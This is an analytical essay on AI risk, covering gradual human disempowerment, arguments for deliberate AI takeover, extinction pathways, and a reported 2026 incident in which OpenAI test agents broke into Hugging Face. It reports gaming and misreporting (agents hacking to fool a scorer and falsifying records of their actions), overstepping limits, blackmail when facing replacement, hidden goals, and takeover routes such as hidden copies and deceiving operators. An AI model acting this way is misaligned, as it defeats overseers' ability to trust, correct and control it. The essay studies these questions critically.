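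Kulveit's reply to Davidson focuses on this dependence. Capital and tax payments are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state, so switching from wages to capital changes nothing. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that wages limit the damage when the state fails, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

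People might also fail to own the right capital. Kulveit pointed out that it is hard to hold a share of everything while an economy is changing radically, because the most valuable companies may be new and private. A co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. But another commenter noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as they restrict people. The rules give wealthy, well-connected humans an advantage over other humans, but they don't transfer wealth to machines.

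People might also keep the title to their wealth but lose control of it. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. Medieval kings had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. David Duvenaud, another co-author, makes a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new source of wealth.

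These examples are weaker than they look. Someone who replied to Kulveit pointed out that kings did not give up power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a war with Parliament, a revolution drove out James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to these three, which is closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss. The aristocrats fit the argument better, since many of them kept their estates while power moved elsewhere. But aristocrats owned the old source of wealth, whereas shareholders in AI companies would own the new one. Both kings and aristocrats also lost their power to other humans.

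Davidson and Kulveit have a similar disagreement about culture. Davidson expects the people who control the money to control culture too, because they decide what to buy. He also expects that anyone whom AI content makes addicted or miserable will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit replies that this takes people's preferences as given, although culture largely forms them. He notes that poor people running anonymous social media accounts can influence the opinions of billionaires. Machines that produce nearly all of a culture could therefore shape what its customers want without having any money.

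One commenter doubted that the number of machines would matter so much. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers who supported it were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If 1 per cent of AI content were pro-human and 99 per cent favoured giving power to AI, both kinds might be about equally entertaining, and people could pick the message they preferred. This reasonably answers the fear that machine content will drown out everything else, but it is less reassuring if each person's feed shows mostly what the feed's owner wants them to see.

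### Honest advisers and AI police

If developers solve alignment, people should have AI advisers that tell them the truth. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the argument, because a few dozen people control the few states and companies that lead in AI. These people would have strong selfish reasons to stay in power. Their advisers would warn them if their present course would leave machines in charge, and could help them agree on something better. Because the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking an agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

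A co-author replies that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent such failures, but asks why political leaders today so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Leaders might also understand the warning and accept the consequences. One co-author imagines a bargain that makes someone rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI does as it pleases with their domain. If enough people take such deals, those who refuse fall behind and may have to take them too. Even leaders who all want to cooperate have to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

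Kulveit also asks whom the advisers would serve. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, officials could come to approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to a president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson answers that officials would see the danger of becoming a rubber stamp and change the systems' goals. He adds that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. His answer works best if officials can still understand and reprogram the systems that run their departments.

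Much depends on how much power a group loses by keeping humans in charge. Suppose two groups start with equal power. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while the other adds the condition that its human members must stay in control. If the condition reduces the second group's power by 5 per cent once, perhaps because the group delays for safety tests, it keeps 95 per cent of its original strength relative to its rival. If the same reduction happens every year, only about 8 per cent is left after 50 years (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08).

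Critics of the argument tend to expect that aligning an AI will put its developers at a disadvantage only once. After that, the AI could compete exactly as its rival does, while its owners make the final decisions about how to use the proceeds. Defenders expect the disadvantage to recur, because each new generation of systems needs checking and a group that skips the checks moves faster. Nobody knows which side is right, and the answer could differ between, say, banking and war.

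Another proposal is to use AI systems as police. They could look for other AI systems that lie, steal or tamper with records, and work as fast as the offenders. This would probably help with outright crime. But a company can do great harm within the law, for instance by designing a product that is as addictive as the rules allow or by misleading people with selected facts. AI police also depend on the state to write the laws and fund enforcement, so they can protect people only if people still control the state. A government that cares mainly about growth may cut their budget.

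Davidson also suggests that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Because the process is slow, people will understand it better once it starts, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time. This is a good reason to work on takeover first, but a weaker reason to delay work on disempowerment, because while people learned about the process they would be losing the strikes, taxes and votes they might use to respond. Gradual disempowerment may also happen quite fast if AI adoption is rapid.

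### Misalignment or rule by a few

Davidson concludes that convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He grants that there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though alignment has been solved, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, and doubts that humans would survive it for long.

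Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means an AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, but agrees that it could not if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson said that even under Kulveit's weaker definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. They also disagree about how hard people would fight to keep control.

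Davidson tested his own view by trying to write the most convincing version of the story he could. In his scenario, about twenty companies build advanced AI, several blocs of countries compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the systems for customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they spend part of their effort on goals that are worthless to people. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind those who do. Users begin to justify using them, for instance by deciding that an AI's own preferences deserve respect or that nobody should worry about events twenty years away. They choose AI products that flatter these beliefs, and companies stop offering blunter ones. Eventually, people can compete only by using systems that divert more than 99 per cent of their output to the systems' own ends.

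He found this story coherent, and more persuasive than he had expected, but thought such a large cultural change unlikely. One of his reasons was that cultures often change because older generations die, and people in this future might live far longer. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everybody.

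The story also depends on AI being misaligned enough to waste most of what it makes but not enough to seize power. Davidson suspects that this middle level is unstable. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, and if those systems were even fairly well aligned, each generation would help to improve the next. If they secretly sabotaged the research instead, the danger would be a deliberate takeover. A co-author replied that well-aligned systems may perform worse than others, so competition could keep people from using them even if alignment were solved. He also thought it a very weak objection that the story depends on misalignment, since in his view present systems are not aligned.

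Davidson's case is stronger for the last few people in power than for everyone else. Neither the paper nor the replies explain in detail how the heads of the leading states and companies would lose control of obedient machines while knowing what was happening. But most people do not run a state or an AI company. A factory worker who can no longer earn a living or affect the government is in much the same position whether a machine or a billionaire makes the decisions. The two outcomes still differ as evidence about non-human intelligence, because if a few people remain in command, humans still rule even though machines have displaced most of humanity from its work.

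### Would people put up with it?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to catastrophe, which she calls accumulative risk, as opposed to "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event is fatal. In her 2025 scenario, many smaller harms from AI build up: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. They weaken political and economic institutions until a chain of shocks causes an irreversible collapse. Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work very efficiently but no longer for people.

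In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts for treating society as passive. He accepts that they improve on purely technical forecasts by including politics and culture, but in his reading, all their feedback loops make matters worse. He thinks a forecast is unlikely to come true if it leaves out how people interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight back.

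Jedlička describes several ways in which the path could change. Beliefs can have effects of their own, just as customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. People who depend on the AI industry for their living may form a bloc to defend it, while those who lose jobs or freedom organise against it. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. In their private lives, some people may come to defend machines they are attached to, while others may rebel against machines that seem to restrict their freedom. On attachment, Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that could not speak.

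These reactions could begin before advanced AI exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people who expect such AI react strongly enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then alarm people into preventing it. He points to early signs such as hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and the 2023 agreement in which the Writers Guild of America won rules on the use of AI.

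Jedlička is right that disempowerment probably wouldn't happen smoothly, and that the same technology could lead to different outcomes in different countries. Davidson similarly expects others to stop imitating people who are visibly harmed by AI. But Jedlička's historical examples give less reason to expect resistance to succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

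Members of the Writers Guild could strike because studios needed scripts that only they could supply. Skilled professionals may well organise better than earlier victims of automation, as Jedlička expects, but their power also comes from being hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove this power. Resistance is therefore most likely to work before AI can do the strikers' jobs, and Jedlička does not estimate whether it would come in time.

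Differences between countries may not protect people either. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its tradition of social protection, could soften the loss of jobs. This would limit disempowerment to some places if cautious countries could keep up with their rivals, but if they fall behind economically or militarily, they may have to copy them. Conflict can also make things worse because, as Jedlička notes, a government that crushes a revolt may end up stronger. He also admits that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that he has not specified when each of his mechanisms would prevail. His criticism widens the range of possible futures and weakens confidence in a smooth decline, but it does not show that people would keep control.

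### What wages and jobs can show

If labour still receives about 60 per cent of US output, the economy still depends heavily on human work, so the argument's central condition, that institutions can do without people, does not yet hold. We therefore cannot tell from present data what would happen if it did. A stable labour share today is compatible with gradual disempowerment later.

A sharp fall would not show which side is right either, because both expect one. Davidson agrees that human wages would disappear in an economy run by very capable AI. He and Kulveit disagree about whether people who no longer earn wages would still control the income from capital and the state that protects it. Testing this would require observing people who have money but whose work nobody needs. Retired people come fairly close, and in many democracies they have a great deal of political influence. But they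 live among working relatives in states that still depend on workers, so their influence might not survive if everyone were in their position.

Employment figures have similar limits. When a company lays people off, AI may be the cause, or managers may be blaming AI for their own bad decisions. Jedlička points out that what the public believes about the cause may matter more for politics than the true cause, but anyone measuring displacement needs the true one. Employment can also stay high while people lose control. An official who approves 240 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. She is still employed and her salary still counts towards labour's share, although the AI has in effect made most of the decisions.

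Studies of how people use AI come closer to measuring this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for what it calls situational disempowerment, which it distinguishes from deferring to the AI. A patient can follow a good doctor's advice without losing control of her life, and a person can defer to AI in the same way. The danger it describes comes from teams of humans and AI assistants. It predicts that people will have to compete with these teams before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully but is cheaper or better, they could drive out people who work alone. More and more important work would then fail to reflect what people value, even with a human in every team.

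Conversations between individuals and chatbots cannot show whether a ministry or a bank has lost the ability to govern itself. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges disagreement about how serious the risk is and uncertainty about what anyone could do. A more direct test of lost control would be whether institutions that have handed a task to AI can take it back. A tax office's staff would still be in charge in an important sense if the office could return to human decisions within a month at modest cost. They would have lost that control if the office had dismissed everyone who understood the rules, even if the AI had never disobeyed an order.

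## Could AI systems seize control deliberately?

The takeover argument concerns machines that disobey people, whereas in the gradual scenarios people can lose control to machines that never do. It starts from the claims that AI systems will become more capable than humans and that training does not reliably determine their goals, so some will end up with goals nobody intended. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so these systems would resist correction. Because they would be more capable than the people correcting them, they could succeed.

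The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, makes this case in *The Problem* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make it for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at everything from science to war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. The book includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which hides its plans from its developer and escapes onto other computers. They offer the story as an illustration because they don't think anyone can predict how a superintelligence would win.

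MIRI gives several reasons to expect AI to become more capable than humans. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and played it better than any human within three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. AI can't practise running a country that way, so it might improve more slowly at such tasks.

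### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies:

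number of copies = computing used in training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year

Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the same amount of computation could run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate, which draws on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

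The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, there would be about 3 million copies at first, fewer than the number of people in many large cities.

People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky replies that the systems might appear to work for a company while using its servers for their own purposes, or might pay, deceive or threaten people to get them to rent buildings and servers for them. He compares the systems to a population planning a revolt, which mostly waits until it has a real chance of winning. But many revolts fail, and systems with only human abilities would make human mistakes while trying to hide a very large operation.

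In his essay, Karnofsky assumes that the systems would work together to overthrow humanity so that he can ask whether they could succeed. The essay gives people who doubt that superintelligence is possible a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that any AI would try.

### Would training produce the wrong goals?

Karnofsky addresses this question in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022). He uses "aim" to mean a state of the world that a system plans to reach, as a chess program plans to reach checkmate. A system can have an aim in this sense without having feelings or consciousness.

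He argues that training can reward deception by accident. Suppose a person grades an AI's answers and is mistaken about 5 questions in every 100. A system that always tells the truth gets 95 good marks, while one that says whatever the grader will believe gets 100. Training therefore favours the second system, even though the grader wants honesty. Asking a panel to check some of the answers would help, but it would also reward a system for fooling the panel. He gives the example of a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects, which learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

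MIRI and Karnofsky both compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet food, status and pleasure, and they invented junk food and birth control. MIRI concludes that training will likewise give AI systems goals that match the developers' intentions only roughly, and that this match will break down as the systems become more capable. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* adds that training on behaviour is a very imprecise way to specify goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour.

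The strongest objection is that the systems' goals may turn out to be good enough. Training is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, since developers can study the results and try again. Today's chatbots usually grasp what a person means, unlike the machines in many older warnings, which followed instructions to the letter with disastrous results. A few grading errors might produce a system that flatters its users rather than one that wants to overthrow them. The goals also don't have to be perfect. Karnofsky would count it as a success if developers could build very powerful systems that don't aim to bring down civilisation.

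MIRI replies that a system can know the right answers in an ethics test without caring about them. It also argues that tests cannot show whether a system would seize power, because one that wanted to would behave well until it had a real chance. MIRI compares this to watching someone play a board game, which won't tell you whether they would abuse real power.

A friendly system and a patient, hostile one would pass the same tests, so good behaviour doesn't prove that a system is safe. But the possibility of hidden hostility isn't evidence that a system's goals are bad. MIRI's confidence that the goals will be wrong must therefore rest mainly on theory and on the comparison with evolution, which is a single case.

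Laboratory tests have shown that AI systems can deceive people. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model hid secret instructions while researchers evaluated it. The researchers had given it those instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can hide a goal, but not that it would develop a dangerous one by itself. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement in a fictional office. Nobody had told them to, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and a model may act differently if it suspects that a situation is not real.

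### Is power useful for every goal?

A robot with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. MIRI makes a similar point with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates them. Karnofsky argues that controlling the world would help with almost any aim, but he finds this part of his case less convincing than the rest. He accepts that a system could have unintended aims that don't lead it to seek control.

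Whether an attempt to seize power makes sense depends on what the system could achieve without one. Let *v* be how well it does by accepting human control, *w* how well it does if it seizes power, *l* how well it does if it tries and fails, and *p* its chance of success. The attempt is worthwhile when

*p* > (*v* − *l*) / (*w* − *l*)

Suppose seizing power would achieve a system's goal completely (*w* = 1) and failing would achieve nothing (*l* = 0). A system that only has to book a flight might expect to do 95 per cent as well under human control as it would after seizing power, so it would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible might expect to do only 5 per cent as well under human control, so a 6 per cent chance would be enough. Power is useful for both goals, but only the second system has much reason to risk trying to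 seize it.

Developers could therefore reduce the danger by giving systems limited goals, but Karnofsky expects competition to push them towards more ambitious ones. If one company's AI builds a successful snack business, a rival will want an AI that builds a bigger one. Limited goals also protect people less as systems become more capable. If the system booking the flight were 99 per cent sure that it could seize power, the formula would favour doing so even for such a small gain.

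The formula leaves out moral restraint. Many people wouldn't take over the world even if they could, because they think it would be wrong. Karnofsky doubts that training would reliably give AI the same restraint, since developers can only punish the attempts to gain power that they notice. Training for honesty faces the same difficulty, so anyone who expects honesty to generalise well has reason to expect the same of restraint.

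### Rival systems and slow experiments

Companies and countries will probably build many advanced AI systems, which might stop one another from taking over. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but would not rely on it. Systems trained in similar ways might end up with similar aims. Even systems with different aims might defeat humanity together and divide the world among themselves, especially if they can check one another's promises more easily than humans can. But a system that helped overthrow humans would have to trust its partners afterwards, and people could reward any system that exposed such a plot. Rivalry would protect people best if at least some of the powerful systems were on their side.

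Others object that a takeover requires physical action, which is slow. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI grants that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time.

Experiments that nobody can speed up can severely limit how much faster thinking accelerates a project. If they take up a fifth of the project's time, even instant thinking makes it only five times faster. If they take up 1 per cent, the limit rises to a hundred times. MIRI expects a superintelligence to reduce this share by planning each experiment carefully, as engineers do with space probes, and by working with tiny machines or microbes that act quickly. This is plausible for some technologies but hard to assess for ones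 that do not exist yet.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that MIRI's conclusions effectively depend on AI improving very fast. Karnofsky's argument depends less on speed. He expects people to put AI in charge of robots, vehicles and weapons because doing so is profitable, so the systems might not have to build an army. If the AI systems had to act slowly in the physical world, people would have more time to notice a takeover, but the extra time would help only if they understood what they saw and could still act.

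### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and each agent was meant to solve them alone, without internet access. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from the research group Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

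The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. They already knew how to work out the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check their methods, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it. METR used AI to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared systems or login details. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer never checked the agents' methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

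Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings contradict the claim that the AI did not know. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

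The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can knowingly break the limits on a task and organise themselves to do it. It also fits Karnofsky's account of training, since the agents put satisfying the scorer ahead of solving the exercises honestly. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they did this to mislead the scorer, not people, but the same methods could have worked on people too.

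The evidence that the agents wanted power is much weaker. Most sought access because they thought it would help them pass a test. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run, because the results might help other agents. Systems determined to preserve themselves would be unlikely to do this. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. This is the best evidence from the incident that AI systems can come to seek power as a means to other goals. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations should examine this question.

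Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company within another six months. They could then weaken the company's security and recruit newer, more capable models. If the company gave them more and more of its work, they might eventually control it, at a time when governments and armies also depended on its systems.

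A reader offered the simpler explanation that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. This is probably right, but it does not refute the takeover argument, which does not require AI systems to want power for its own sake. The explanation does suggest a limit to how far the agents would have gone, because an agent that has passed its test has little reason to keep control of anything. Cotra's scenario therefore needs systems with more lasting goals than these agents seem to have had.

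Her scenario also depends on weak safeguards. OpenAI reports that in a later test, its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also found that its existing monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if the company had switched it on. OpenAI made these measurements itself and has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed. The results suggest that ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents, but not that they would stop more capable agents trying to deceive people.

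The incident also bears on whether AI systems would keep one another in check. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused, and one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But nearly all the agents were copies of two OpenAI models, and about 95 per cent were copies of the same one. Their cooperation is a good reason not to rely on copies of a model to police one another, but it is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would conspire.

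### How takeover differs from gradual loss of control

A takeover could happen much faster than gradual disempowerment. AI systems might prepare for years, but the seizure could be over before people organised a response.

The warning signs also differ. Gradual disempowerment would leave public evidence, because nobody has to hide that wages are falling or that a government department has closed, though people might disagree about what the evidence meant. A system planning a takeover would try to hide what it was doing. Karnofsky expects some early attempts to fail in public, after which developers would train the systems not to try again. This training might make the systems safer or only teach them not to get caught, and it could be hard to tell which from outside.

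Even clear warning signs don't guarantee a response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

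Preventing a takeover is partly a technical problem. Developers would have to give AI systems safe goals, detect deception, and keep the ability to shut the systems down. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if they succeeded, and its remedies are mainly political and economic. It could also make a takeover easier, because society would already have handed its factories and weapons to AI.

Both require coordination, since one cautious company can't protect people from a reckless one. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, but other developers did not have to do the same. MIRI therefore wants governments to build an international "off switch" for the most advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

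However, the incentives to cooperate differ from those in the gradual scenarios, where a country can gain on its rivals by refusing to limit AI. If MIRI is right, a country that builds superintelligence first gains nothing, because it loses control of the system along with everyone else. Governments that believed this would have little reason to race, but a government might still race if it thought it could control the system or that a rival was about to build one anyway.

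## Would a humanity that had lost control die out?

People who lose control of their institutions, gradually or in a takeover, are still alive at that point. Public warnings often leave out what happens to them next. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which covers warnings by researchers at Anthropic, names two broad paths to catastrophe. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it, but neither path explains why nobody would survive.

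*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, is largely about this gap. It treats extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, each needing its own argument. If *F* is some dangerous process involving AI, then

P(extinction | *F*) = 1 − *Q*

where *Q* is the probability that people avoid extinction once *F* has happened. The Sienickis put no number on *Q*, but its size matters a great deal. Suppose two people both give a 20 per cent chance to losing control. If one thinks *Q* is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.1, they should expect extinction by this route with probabilities of 2 per cent and 18 per cent. *Q* also depends on the period in question, since people might survive for a century after losing control and still die out later.

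### Why catastrophe falls short of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out.

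They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming would also leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get industry to produce them in huge quantities without international monitors noticing.

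Disease is the clearest example of how far a catastrophe can fall short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of 8 billion people alive, it would have to kill all but one in every two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but isolated communities would be hard to reach. If one person in 10,000 lived in a community that cut itself off, about 800,000 people would survive however deadly the diseases were.

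The team therefore found extinction immensely difficult but not impossible. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to recruit human helpers and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going without people. The last matters because society would collapse well before the last survivors died, and the AI would have to kill those who remained without the help of human engineers.

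*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by the Cambridge researcher Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, sets a similar standard. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and overcome people's ability to learn and respond. The 1918 influenza, one of the worst pandemics on record, killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population.

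In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

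The reply is right that a takeover would make most of Vermeer's requirements easier to meet, although a reader objected that it changes the question, since RAND had asked whether particular weapons could kill everyone. An AI that already ran the factories and armies would not have to seize them, and it would have less need to hide. But the Dutch example also shows that control need not lead to extinction. During the occupation the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, while most other Dutch people survived. Control made mass murder far easier, but the occupiers did not want to kill everybody. After a takeover, then, human survival would depend less on the AI's abilities than on its goals and what it needed the planet for.

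### From lost control to the last survivor

An AI that had taken over might kill people because it saw them as a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would have little reason to leave clever antagonists behind, particularly since people might build other AIs. For this to end in extinction, the AI would have to keep wanting people dead, and keep its machines running, until it had found the last isolated village, which might take years or decades. Its motive would weaken as it succeeded, because a few thousand herders without computers could not build a rival AI. Self-defence therefore better explains disarming humanity, or even killing billions, than hunting down the last survivors, although an AI that wanted complete certainty might do that too.

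Machines could also kill people as a side effect of doing something else. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Amadori and colleagues quote, Bostrom points out that human bodies contain useful resources and that people depend on many more around them. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly describes a system that reshapes the Earth's environment because it is indifferent to whether people survive.

Waste heat from machines could drive humanity extinct. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines used a thousand times as much power as people do now and got it from nuclear fission or fusion, their waste heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, not counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. Ten times that much power would warm it by about 70°C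 and leave nowhere for people to live. The machines would have to keep expanding on Earth, perhaps for centuries, even though they could expand into space instead. They would also have to keep operating in the heat, which is bad for computers.

Neglect could kill people faster. If machines ran the farms, ports and power grids and then stopped serving people, most city dwellers would run out of food within months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two ways such services can fail together. They may share a weakness, such as the same faulty software, or one failure may cause the next, as when a power cut stops the telephones, which delays repairs. Independent backups and people who still know how to do the work can limit both kinds of failure.

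But neglect alone would probably not cause extinction. Roughly two billion people still live on small farms, and if the machines stopped working, survivors could plant crops on the idle land. Everyone would die only if something kept the survivors off the land, such as machines that were still using it. People might also have forgotten how to farm, but they would need to relearn it in only a few places.

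People could also die out by having too few children. AI companions might replace partners, or AI rulers might discourage births. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves this route out because it covers only futures in which most or all people are killed, and it includes an apology in case the omission is a moral or conceptual failing.

Low birth rates would take centuries to end the species. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women everywhere had half that number, the population would halve each generation, and 8 billion people would fall to about 3,800 after 21 generations, or roughly 630 years. At 1.5 children per woman, the same fall would take about 1,300 years.

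The low birth rate would also have to hold in every group. Suppose 8 million people, one in a thousand, belong to communities that average three children per woman and pass this habit on. After ten generations there would be about 280 million of them, while everyone else would have shrunk to about 8 million. Low fertility could cause extinction only if something prevented such groups from growing, such as a government that limited births or a shortage of land.

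### A wage below the price of food

Killing and enforced limits on births need someone to carry them out, but people could also lose their food through ordinary buying and selling, as Moravec predicted. Suppose an hour of AI costs $1 and does ten human hours of some task. Nobody will then pay a person more than $0.10 an hour for that task. In general, if an AI hour costs *p* and replaces *k* human hours, the highest wage a person can expect is

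*w* = *p* / *k*

An eight-hour day at this wage earns 80 cents. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day.

A common answer is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where they are least far behind AI. Suppose an AI can do in one hour what takes a person ten hours in translation or 1,000 hours in chip design. If AI time is scarce and an hour of it earns $100 in chip design, using that hour for translation means giving up $100. Human translators can then charge up to $10 an hour, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

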